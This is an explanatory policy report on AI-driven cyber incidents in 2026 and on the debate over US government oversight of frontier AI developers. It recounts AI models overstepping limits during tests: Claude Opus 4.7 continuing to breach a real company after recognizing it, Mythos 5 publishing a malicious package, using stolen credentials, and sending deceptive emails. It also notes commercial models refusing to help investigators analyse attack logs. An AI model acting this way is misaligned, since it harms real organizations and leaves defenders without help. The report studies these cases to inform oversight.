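After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Claude was doing exercises much like OpenAI's in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Claude was told that everything was simulated and that there was no internet connection, but the environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

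In one exercise, the made-up target had the same name as a real company's website. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 got into the real company's systems, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, it eventually identified the system as real but kept going.

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in. Early in its reasoning, it had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

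In the last case, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped on its own when it identified the company as real.

Anthropic blamed the faulty setup more than the models. That seems fair for the early steps, since Claude had been told that nothing outside the exercise was reachable. The setup is a weaker excuse for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing a real company.

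On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had missed a batch of transcripts in its first search and found them in August while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases. SecurityWeek reported that Mythos 5's recklessness worried Anthropic more than any other behavior in those cases.

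Other testers had similar problems. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that a Meta model broke into another company's systems after Irregular made a configuration mistake. Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in its July tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The 19 actions included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails to software maintainers.

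### What this says about hospitals and power grids

The summer's incidents are strong evidence that AI agents can break into a well-run technology company without a person directing them. Before July, this was mostly a forecast based on laboratory tests. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and told defenders to prepare for attackers who use AI to act faster and coordinate better than people can.

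These incidents are much weaker evidence about an attack that cuts off electricity or closes an emergency room. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported that its agents had reached a hospital or a utility. The agents at Hugging Face copied data and collected credentials, and were not trying to shut anything down. They also had resources that few criminals could match, including an unreleased model and enough computing power to run tens of thousands of agents for days.

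OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, which the original test lacked, and found that they could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. So a company can probably prevent most accidents of this kind. But a criminal running a downloaded model would leave the safeguards out, and OpenAI expects open models to be about as capable soon.

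Anthropic's cases may be closer to what a small hospital should worry about. Claude got in with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and neither of the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed the break-in.

Hugging Face's investigators also had trouble getting AI to help them read the record of the attack. The commercial models they tried first refused because the record was full of real attack commands. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own computers, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. A hospital without AI engineers could not have switched so easily.

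### The framework nobody could read

The administration finished its review framework by the 1 August deadline in Executive Order 14409. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

On 4 August Cairncross's office went through it with more than ten companies, including those three, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) reports that Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick were leading the policy together, with no single official in charge.

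The public knows about the framework through people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, based on their accounts, that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. "Closed" means the developer does not let others download the model. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", although the June order had based the decision on cyber ability alone.

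During the review of up to 30 days, the models would stay in high-security facilities with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they wanted to review models that were nearly ready for release. Employees would have limited access. Nolan took this to mean the company's own employees, in which case a developer couldn't use a new model freely while the government was checking it.

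Even so, the framework would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that carried out most of it, so the model would not have gone through a review before release.

The exclusion of open models is a bigger gap. Nolan pointed out that it leaves out the models that worry Washington most, such as those of the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American review was never likely to reach those developers, but the exclusion also covers American open models. Developers cannot take these back once people have downloaded them, so they should be checked for dangerous abilities before release. The exclusion does spare smaller developers a process that they may not have the staff for. Some of them were still unhappy, because they feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government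 approval.

#### Why the White House kept it secret

The administration never fully explained why it kept the framework secret. The June order classified the tests and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for the reasons, according to *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Officials had told the companies they planned a public event that month to promote the framework.

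Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because developers could train a model to do well or badly on questions they had seen. The case is weaker for hiding which agencies do the reviewing, how long a company has to wait or how it can object. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). He argued that secret, voluntary rules were no way to regulate such an important technology.

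Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the White House was building a licensing system in all but name, and a more arbitrary one than anything under President Biden. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also doubted that the process was voluntary. She told Gao that a company could hardly refuse once the White House had decided that its model was a security risk, which was a reasonable conclusion after what had happened to Fable in June.

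The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### The senators' nine questions

The day before the White House meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to Rubio, Bessent, Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. They were Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, who had sponsored the AI security bill with Young. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee.

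The letter, published by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), cited the OpenAI attack as proof that the government could not be passive, but most of it was about the Fable suspension. The senators accepted that officials might have had real security concerns, but objected that nobody could predict when the government would step in again. They argued that customers would protect themselves by choosing Chinese models. As evidence, they noted that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension and that Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to investigate the attack. The second example is a little unfair to the administration, since the American companies' own safeguards got in the way.

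They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days to nine questions:

1. What standards and public process does the government use to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict?
2. Which laws allow such restrictions, and will officials use export controls again against foreigners inside the United States?
3. Which agencies and officials evaluate the risk and make the decisions?
4. Can independent experts take part in the testing?
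5. How can a company learn of a decision, present evidence and appeal?
6. When will officials impose, narrow or lift restrictions, and how will they tell a single jailbreak from an unacceptable danger?
7. What legal authority do officials have when they ask a company to change a model, and how do they record those requests?
8. How will the government avoid cutting off customers, allies, infrastructure operators and harmless foreign employees?
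9. Could its actions so far push people toward Chinese models?

In their third question, the senators asked about the role of several bodies, including the National Security Council. Rubio had therefore received a question about the council's role in AI policy seven weeks before Young asked him to give the council a role. The two requests differ a good deal. Young asked for conversations, while the Democrats wanted published rules and eventually a law. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), a press release from Senator Mark Warner's office, contrasted the Democrats' approach with case-by-case regulation.

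### Left and right ask for publication

Twenty-eight organizations wrote to Trump on 9 September to demand only that he publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that wants enforceable federal AI rules, and the Center for Democracy and Technology signed first. The other signers ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for smaller government. Thierer's R Street Institute signed too.

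They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts of the framework for national security, but they wanted it to disclose the standards, the requirements and how the process worked. They argued that early access to the models came with the power to keep them from everyone else, and that the public should be able to see how officials used that power. They also thought Congress needed to read the framework before writing its own rules.

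They also argued on competition grounds that if only the largest companies knew the rules, those companies could plan for them and perhaps influence them, while smaller and open-source developers had to guess. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, made the same point and noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. This seems right even if no company behaved badly, since a developer that knows a review is coming can set aside a month for it.

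### The companies ask for rules and Trump resists

By mid-September the heads of three leading developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, were publicly asking for more government oversight (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Musk had reportedly opposed even the voluntary order in May.

They had been warning that AI could do enormous harm. Amodei argued for hurrying because he thought AI might go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in the years Congress would need to pass a law, Gao reports. Anthropic had already called for the government to have the power to block releases, and it also wanted mandatory tests and independent evaluations.

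OpenAI mainly wanted one national standard in place of separate state laws. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the state laws were using up effort that could go into safety research. Anthropic opposed overriding them unless Congress passed something at least as strong. The companies agreed there should be federal rules, but they might not accept the same law.

Trump led the opposition to limiting AI, and on 14 September he dismissed efforts to do so as a "conspiracy". *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) notes that his administration usually cited the race with China. Delay does matter if Chinese developers are only a little behind. But the administration had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for more than two weeks in June, and a law with clear criteria might have caused a shorter delay.

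The companies' proposals also deserved scrutiny. A large developer can afford mandatory testing much more easily than a new competitor can, and the coalition had just warned about rules that favor the biggest companies. That does not make the companies' warnings false, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both just admitted to break-ins by their own models.

Other Republicans mostly sided with the president. Vance, who had been alarmed in April, urged caution, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was an exception and had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. House Democrats met privately to discuss a stronger response.

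Even senators who wanted rules doubted that Congress would act. Warner said that it never acted until it had "a holy heck moment." Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked why anyone expected it to deal with AI when it could not pass a budget. The 2024 roadmap that Young helped write had recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and its safeguards, and Congress had done little about it.

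## 24 September 2026: what Young's letter asked for

Young asked for recurring discussions among federal officials, leading AI developers and cybersecurity experts, according to the announcement that Targeted News Service carried. Gold wrote that Young wanted formal talks to better understand the dangers AI poses to national security. The full letter may also name specific incidents behind his warning about hospitals and electric grids, or set a deadline for a reply.

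Vance had already phoned several of the companies' chief executives in April, and Cairncross's office had briefed more than ten companies on the review framework in August. But officials held these conversations in response to particular events, such as an alarming new model or a finished set of rules. With regular meetings, officials might hear about a problem before it became an emergency, and they would already know whom to call when one came.

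The request also fit the administration's stated policy. In March the White House had urged Congress to make sure that national security agencies could understand the risks of frontier models, partly by working with the companies that build them, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Federal Government Should Partner with Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (2026). To do this, the center, a think tank, wanted agencies and developers to test models together against realistic attack scenarios. It also wanted a permanent channel through which agencies would learn early about new attack techniques.

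*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the month Young wrote, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned with a warning that AI could threaten human survival, and Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Companies also disclosed new cases of agents breaking into outside systems, including government websites, during tests. On 13 September, Trump conceded that AI needed some regulation but did not say what kind, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Young took the danger more seriously than Trump did, but did not ask him to accept any new rules. Tact may explain that, but Young had also preferred light regulation for years.

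### Was this a call for more oversight?

The headline on Gold's article, "Republican presses White House for more AI oversight", makes Young's request sound tougher than it was. Oversight usually means that officials can check what a company is doing and, if necessary, make it stop. The discussions Young asked for would not give them that power. A company could attend, describe only what it wanted to, and change nothing afterwards. Officials who understood the threats better might later decide to regulate.

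Others were asking for much more. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026), published the same day, covered the states' appeal for regulation, which also cited risks to national security and infrastructure.

Eight days earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies had written to the Senate's leaders. They wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set enforceable safety standards. They also wanted more examination of models before deployment and independent audits that companies could not refuse. They asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

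### How talks compare with stronger measures

Regular discussions are the weakest of five ways in which the government could keep an eye on AI developers.

| Measure | What officials would learn | What they could compel |
|---|---|---|
| Regular discussions | Whatever companies and experts choose to tell them | Nothing |
| Mandatory incident reports | Break-ins, thefts and other failures that companies have noticed | A prompt report |
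| Mandatory testing before release | What a model can do and how well its safeguards work | Access to the model, and a delay if the law allows one |
| Binding standards | Whether companies follow the rules, provided someone inspects them | Changes in how companies build, guard and release models |
| Mandatory outside audits | Whether companies' claims about themselves are true | Access to records, staff and systems |

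Mandatory reports, an idea Banks had raised in May, would help most with incidents that a company would prefer to keep quiet. But companies can only report what they have found, and Anthropic did not find a January break-in until August. A reporting law also has to define an incident, and early signs of trouble may not fit the definition. The notes that OpenAI's agents began leaving each other in May probably would not have fit. An engineer who knew about something that odd could mention it in a discussion. But the OpenAI managers who dealt with the July outage did not know about the notes, so the people the company sent to Washington might not have known either.

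Testing gives officials their own evidence, so they don't have to rely on a company's description. Executive Order 14409 already provides for testing, but only when a developer volunteers. The results may also not be shared widely, since the order lets the director of the NSA decide when to share them with developers and researchers, as Senator Budd's office (2026) pointed out. Regular meetings could be a good place to share them. The meetings could also cover models that a company never plans to release, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

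Binding standards could have done more about that attack than any talks. A rule could, for example, require companies to monitor every test in which an agent practices hacking, which according to OpenAI would have warned staff in time. But it is hard to know what to require of models that change every few months. Officials who talked to engineers regularly would probably write better rules, so the talks could be a step toward standards as well as a substitute for them.

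Audits address the problem of trust. METR's investigation at OpenAI was a kind of audit, but OpenAI agreed to it and could remove confidential material from the report. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies welcomed such voluntary openness but argued that it goes only as far as the companies allow. If audits were mandatory, the law would set how long the auditors stay and what a company can withhold.

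The advantage of talks is that they could start within weeks. The four stronger measures would need Congress to act before they could bind every developer, and Congress was not close to agreement. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Congress struggling to find consensus while Trump opposed regulation. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate. In September 2026, the likely alternative to Young's talks was therefore the voluntary review framework and occasional phone calls.

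### Why the National Security Council?

The Department of Health and Human Services works with hospitals on security, the Energy Department with power companies, the Environmental Protection Agency with water systems, and the Treasury with banks. An AI model that could attack one of these sectors could probably attack the others. CISA tries to coordinate the departments' work, but it is one agency within one department and cannot give orders to cabinet secretaries. The council can bring the secretaries and the intelligence agencies together and take disagreements like the one between Bessent and Cairncross to the president.

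The council has much less influence over the private companies that own and operate most of the infrastructure. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* explains that these companies do not have to cooperate with the government except under a few regulations, contracts and emergency powers. The electric grid is a partial exception, because large power plants and transmission lines have to meet federal cybersecurity standards. But those standards come from an energy regulator, and they do not cover many small local utilities. The council could not order a hospital to install a patch or an AI developer to delay a model.

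Developers might still find an invitation from the White House hard to refuse. After the Fable suspension in June, they all knew that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market in an evening. Fear of that might bring them to a meeting, but it would also make them careful about what they said there.

#### The overlap with the National Cyber Director

Cairncross already had a strong claim to this work. Congress created his post in 2021, but the first two directors struggled for influence because President Biden relied on a strong cyber team at the National Security Council. Under Trump, Cairncross became the main voice on cybersecurity in the White House.

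Cairncross had also received a similar request in a May letter from House members, which Representative Latta's office (2026) published. That month he had his own plan for a center under the Director of National Intelligence to evaluate new models. Lawfare argued that this made sense given the intelligence agencies' knowledge of both AI and hacking.

A new series of NSC meetings could therefore revive an old rivalry or make the same few experts repeat themselves to different offices. Rubio had also cut the council's staff sharply in 2025 and was running the State Department at the same time. If Young only wanted someone to organize fixes for software flaws, Cairncross was the better person to ask.

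The council makes more sense for threats that go beyond software. If a foreign government used an AI model to attack a power grid, the United States would have to decide how to respond with diplomacy, sanctions or force. Cairncross's office does not make those decisions. AI might also help someone make a biological weapon, a threat largely outside a cyber director's job. One of two similar proposals that appeared over the summer focused mainly on that threat.

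### An AI threat fusion center

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposed a fusion center on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced its break-in. A fusion center is an office where people from different organizations combine what they know about a threat. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues that the government and the AI companies each have half of the information they need. The companies know what their models can do, while the intelligence agencies know who is trying to acquire dangerous abilities and how, but keep most of that information highly classified.

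Hersman compared the Fable suspension to a "pickup game", in which officials and Anthropic had no agreed facts and made up the rules as they went. She thought the episode had badly damaged trust between them and that more contact was the remedy.

She also thought the government was preparing too narrowly. Cyberattacks are common, and defenders already have ways to share unclassified information about them. She found no comparable arrangement between the government and AI companies for biological attacks, which are rare. She cited a test in which a 2025 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, but acknowledged that the test measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

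Hersman points to similar ideas from other research groups. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted a single federal office to gather information on AI risks, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued for sharing national security intelligence with developers. A permanent center would have its biggest advantage over Young's discussions in sharing such intelligence, because its staff could hold security clearances and work on the same problem every day. People at an occasional meeting may not be able to discuss the most important evidence.

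A center would also take longer to set up, because someone has to find the money, get the staff cleared and decide which companies can join. Young's meetings could begin without any of that and show whether a center was worth building.

### A weekly AI risks council

Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, wanted something faster and more forceful. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 25 August 2026), she proposed that the government convene weekly meetings between its top security officials and technical leaders from the main AI developers. They would review recent incidents, near misses and new abilities, including what American spies had learned about Chinese models. They would then ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was, and what the government should do now if it were true.

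Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in that evidence, and steps to reduce the risk. It would go to one senior White House official, who would be responsible for what happened next. That official could order more government testing, start an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

Easterly compared the summer's incidents to the warnings before the attacks of September 11, 2001, when agencies held separate pieces of information that nobody put together. People remember the warnings that came true and forget the many that did not, which weakens the comparison. Easterly accepted that not every warning justifies drastic action, but a group that meets weekly to imagine the worst could easily overreact, as the government arguably did over the Fable jailbreak. It would help to write down the evidence against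 each scenario and to have engineers from several companies there to challenge the scenarios.

Her proposal drew on her experience at CISA, where she had set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. Through it, technology companies, infrastructure operators and officials share threat information and plan defenses together. She said it was imperfect but had shown that fierce competitors would cooperate on security. It had no regular schedule, and no one had to act on what it found. She insisted that the new council could not be "just another discussion group". Young's request, made a month later, risks creating such a group.

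Young and Easterly both wanted regular meetings with developers. Young's request would be much stronger if the NSC borrowed two things from Easterly, neither of which would need a new law: a written assessment after each meeting and a named official who had to respond to it.

Easterly's plan is also limited, because she wanted to avoid new legislation. Her official could order government agencies to test a model but could not make a company hand one over. Giving that official more power would also give companies more reason to keep bad news out of the weekly meeting. Companies might answer more honestly under Young's weaker version, but officials would be less able to act on the answers.

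### Objections to private talks

The public might never learn what was said. A federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover the National Security Council, so a journalist cannot use it to get the council's minutes. The council's papers usually stay closed until at least five years after a president leaves office. The administration had also just refused to publish its review framework. By June, Axios' *AI+ Government* was describing a system in which officials influenced companies case by case, with few published standards. More private meetings could make that system less transparent.

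Some secrecy is necessary, because discussions of how to shut down a hospital network should not be public. The council could still publish its attendees and topics, and brief the congressional intelligence committees on the rest. Young recognized the need for some openness in his 2025 bill on AI security, which called for a public report.

Critics could also object that companies would use the meetings to lobby. The people who know most about frontier models work for businesses that want to sell them. They could exaggerate a danger that only large developers can afford to guard against, or play down one that might delay a release. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* supports stronger partnerships and channels for sharing information with the government. Because the forum represents the leading developers, its support is good evidence that they would attend, but much weaker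 evidence that the public would benefit.

Keeping the companies out would be worse, because officials would know less and executives could still phone the White House, as Amazon's did before the Fable suspension. In a regular meeting, rival developers and independent experts could challenge a claim before anyone acted on it, provided they were invited. Cybersecurity experts who do not work for AI companies would be a useful check, as would people who run hospitals and utilities. Cantwell and Rounds asked for a similar gathering in November, in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee. They named infrastructure operators and open-source developers among the participants and gave the group specific defensive tasks.

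The objection that the discussions carry no power to enforce is harder to answer. A company with something to hide can stay away or not mention it, and no one at the NSC can demand its records, though other parts of the government can. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their recent security incidents. Discussions could help officials decide which documents to request.

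But the White House and Congress could also use the talks as an excuse to do nothing else. Nothing in Young's record suggests he wanted that, and his bill with Cantwell would give government testing a permanent basis in law. Still, an administration that disliked regulation could hold a meeting every month, say it was dealing with the problem, and leave every decision about safety to the companies.

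## How AI could help attack hospitals and electric grids

Most cyberattacks on large organizations go through similar stages, listed in Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). The attacker studies the target and gets into one computer, often with a stolen password or through an unpatched vulnerability. The attacker then sets up a way to return, collects more passwords, gains administrator access and moves from machine to machine. Finally, the attacker may steal data, lock files for ransom or shut something down.

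AI can save attackers time at nearly every stage. A model can read everything a hospital has published about its staff and software in minutes, and write a convincing email to any employee. Once inside the network, an intruder spends much of the time trying something, reading the error message and trying again, which AI agents do very quickly.

AI also replaces some of the skill an attack requires. A criminal who had never seen a particular kind of database used to need help from someone who had. A model can provide at least a little knowledge of almost every kind. One person can also direct AI agents against many targets at once.

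### Office networks and control systems

A power company handles email, bills and customer records on ordinary office computers, and uses separate control systems to open and close the switches that send electricity to a town. Hospitals have a similar division between the computers that hold patient records and the equipment that runs scanners, drug pumps and ventilation.

Control systems are usually harder to attack. Their owners often separate them from the internet and the office network, so an intruder has to find a way across. The equipment differs from site to site, and an attacker who wants to cause a large blackout has to understand how the rest of the grid will react. Engineers also install safety devices that work without a computer, and staff can often run equipment by hand.

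They are harder to patch for some of the same reasons. An office computer can restart overnight, but a hospital has to avoid restarting a ventilator while a patient is using it. Operators often have to wait for the manufacturer to test a patch on that exact equipment, and then for a planned shutdown. Some machines stay in use for decades, long after the manufacturer stops supporting them. In a May letter to Cairncross, members of the U.S. House of Representatives said infrastructure operators fix flaws slowly partly because of old systems, small security staffs and operating constraints.

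But an attacker may not need to reach the control systems. If doctors can't open patient records, a hospital can be in serious trouble even with every medical device working.

### Two attacks without AI

In February 2024, criminals used a stolen password to log in to Change Healthcare, a company that handles insurance claims and prescriptions for much of the American health system. The remote access service they used required no second proof of identity. Nine days later, they locked the company's systems with ransomware. Change Healthcare's owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom, but many services stayed down for weeks.

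The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March. Ninety-four percent reported financial damage, and 74 percent reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorize treatment. The criminals caused this harm, and took data on about 190 million people, without breaking into the hospitals' own networks.

The attack on Ukraine's grid took more preparation. On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional companies. Months earlier, they had entered the companies' office networks through emails with malicious attachments and collected passwords that let them into the control systems. On the day of the attack, they used the companies' control software to open switches at dozens of substations. They also disabled equipment that staff needed to close the switches remotely, and flooded a call center with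 fake calls. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

The Ukrainian attack needed specialists, but much of their work during the months of preparation was ordinary hacking of office computers. An attacker with good AI agents might finish that preparation much faster.

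### What AI models can do in tests

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to take over. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

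Mythos also solved 73 percent of the institute's short expert-level exercises. No model could solve any of those before April 2025.

A second range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control equipment. Mythos failed to finish it in April, but it got stuck in the office network, so the test gave little information about its skill with industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts in May. This is the most relevant test result for Young's warning about the grid.

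The institute later built harder ranges. On 1 December it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, which is a company network despite its name. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

| Published | Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones (company) | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower (industrial) | Mythos Preview | Not solved |
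| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy (better-secured company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not solved |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that price, an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

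These ranges are in some ways easier to attack than a well-run company. The two earlier ones had no security staff or defensive tools, did not penalize a model for setting off alarms, and gave it network access from the start. Zero Energy had no defenders watching either, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The AI Security Institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public using ChatGPT would not get the same results. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models, and the institute planned to test other companies' models later.

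#### How quickly the skill is growing

The institute also estimates the longest cyber task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, the estimate was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months.

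Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by so much that the institute no longer had long enough tasks to measure them. Mythos succeeded every time at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. The exact pace is uncertain because there were only six of these tasks and the institute had timed people on only a few of them. The institute had also limited how much text a model could process per task, which made the models look weaker than they were.

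Criminals mostly can't use the strongest models without safeguards, but they can download open models. According to the AI Security Institute, open models trailed the best closed models in cyber skill by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and the gap had since narrowed. With the same delay, an open model as good as the April version of Mythos would appear between October 2026 and February 2027. The institute warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat a jump as large as Mythos's.

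Keeping a model private is also only a partial safeguard. The House members cited a Bloomberg report that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos in April through an outside vendor.

#### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

In June, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos had broken into classified systems. He may have seen classified evidence through the Intelligence Committee, but some experts doubted his statement.

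How the model got in matters a great deal, because classified networks normally have no connection to the internet and an outside attacker would have had to cross that gap first. If officials had placed Mythos inside a classified network to test its defenses, as the British institute did with its simulated networks, its success would be much easier to believe. It would still be alarming, because spies and dishonest employees sometimes get inside too.

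The public tests can't settle the question. In April the institute said it could not be sure that Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. Warner's statement is therefore weak evidence about hospitals and power companies, at least until someone publishes what the model was asked to do and what it was given at the start.

### AI-enabled attacks on real organizations

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organizations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers got into a few of them. They told Claude it was doing legitimate security testing and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless.

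Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down, such as reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic published few technical details for outsiders to check its account. But the general account became much easier to believe after agents broke into Hugging Face in July with nobody directing them.

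#### ARTEX

By autumn, criminals had a cheaper option in ARTEX, a free program that connects AI agents to hacking tools and lets them carry out most of an attack from a goal written in ordinary language. Users supply their own AI model. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) names the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer. Li said that ARTEX was for authorized testing and took it down on 8 October, but copies were already circulating.

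The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organizations in about ten sectors, including energy and healthcare. Some gained administrator access less than three hours after choosing a target. The attackers mostly used cheap DeepSeek models, so restrictions on Mythos or GPT-6 would not have stopped them. The DeepSeek models showed no noticeable safeguards when the user described the work as security testing.

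In South Korea, attackers used ARTEX to take personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another campaign targeted customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, but its size is less clear. The FBI alert of 13 November describes access to more than 2,250 organizations' accounts, while a later copy in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins. Some of those attempts may have failed, so the figure of 2,250 may overstate the number of victims.

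On 5 December the FBI warned of a wider shift to "largely automated cyberattacks". The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for AI, says that attackers had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. But the bureau's best-documented examples involved data and accounts, not blackouts or closed emergency rooms.

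#### The attacks in Japan

Attacks on Japanese companies and financial institutions that autumn led to large data leaks. In the November letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Cantwell and Rounds cited them as a sign of how AI was strengthening attackers. They did not say how much AI had contributed to each attack.

*Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX in dozens of attacks across Japan, South Korea and the United States. So AI very probably helped with some of the Japanese attacks, but it would be a mistake to blame it for all of them, because hackers were stealing data from large companies long before they had AI agents.

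### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 percent of the world's websites, including many government sites. On 21 October its developers released emergency patches for two vulnerabilities, known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a web server without a password. The PHP Foundation and the FBI told website owners to patch immediately or take their sites offline. Government services in Britain, Finland and Japan were among those disrupted, according to ABC News' *What to know about the AI-detected security hole* (2026).

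*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that a security audit had flagged one of the flaws two years earlier, in 2024. PHP's volunteers could not agree on a fix because every option risked breaking other software. They also knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw.

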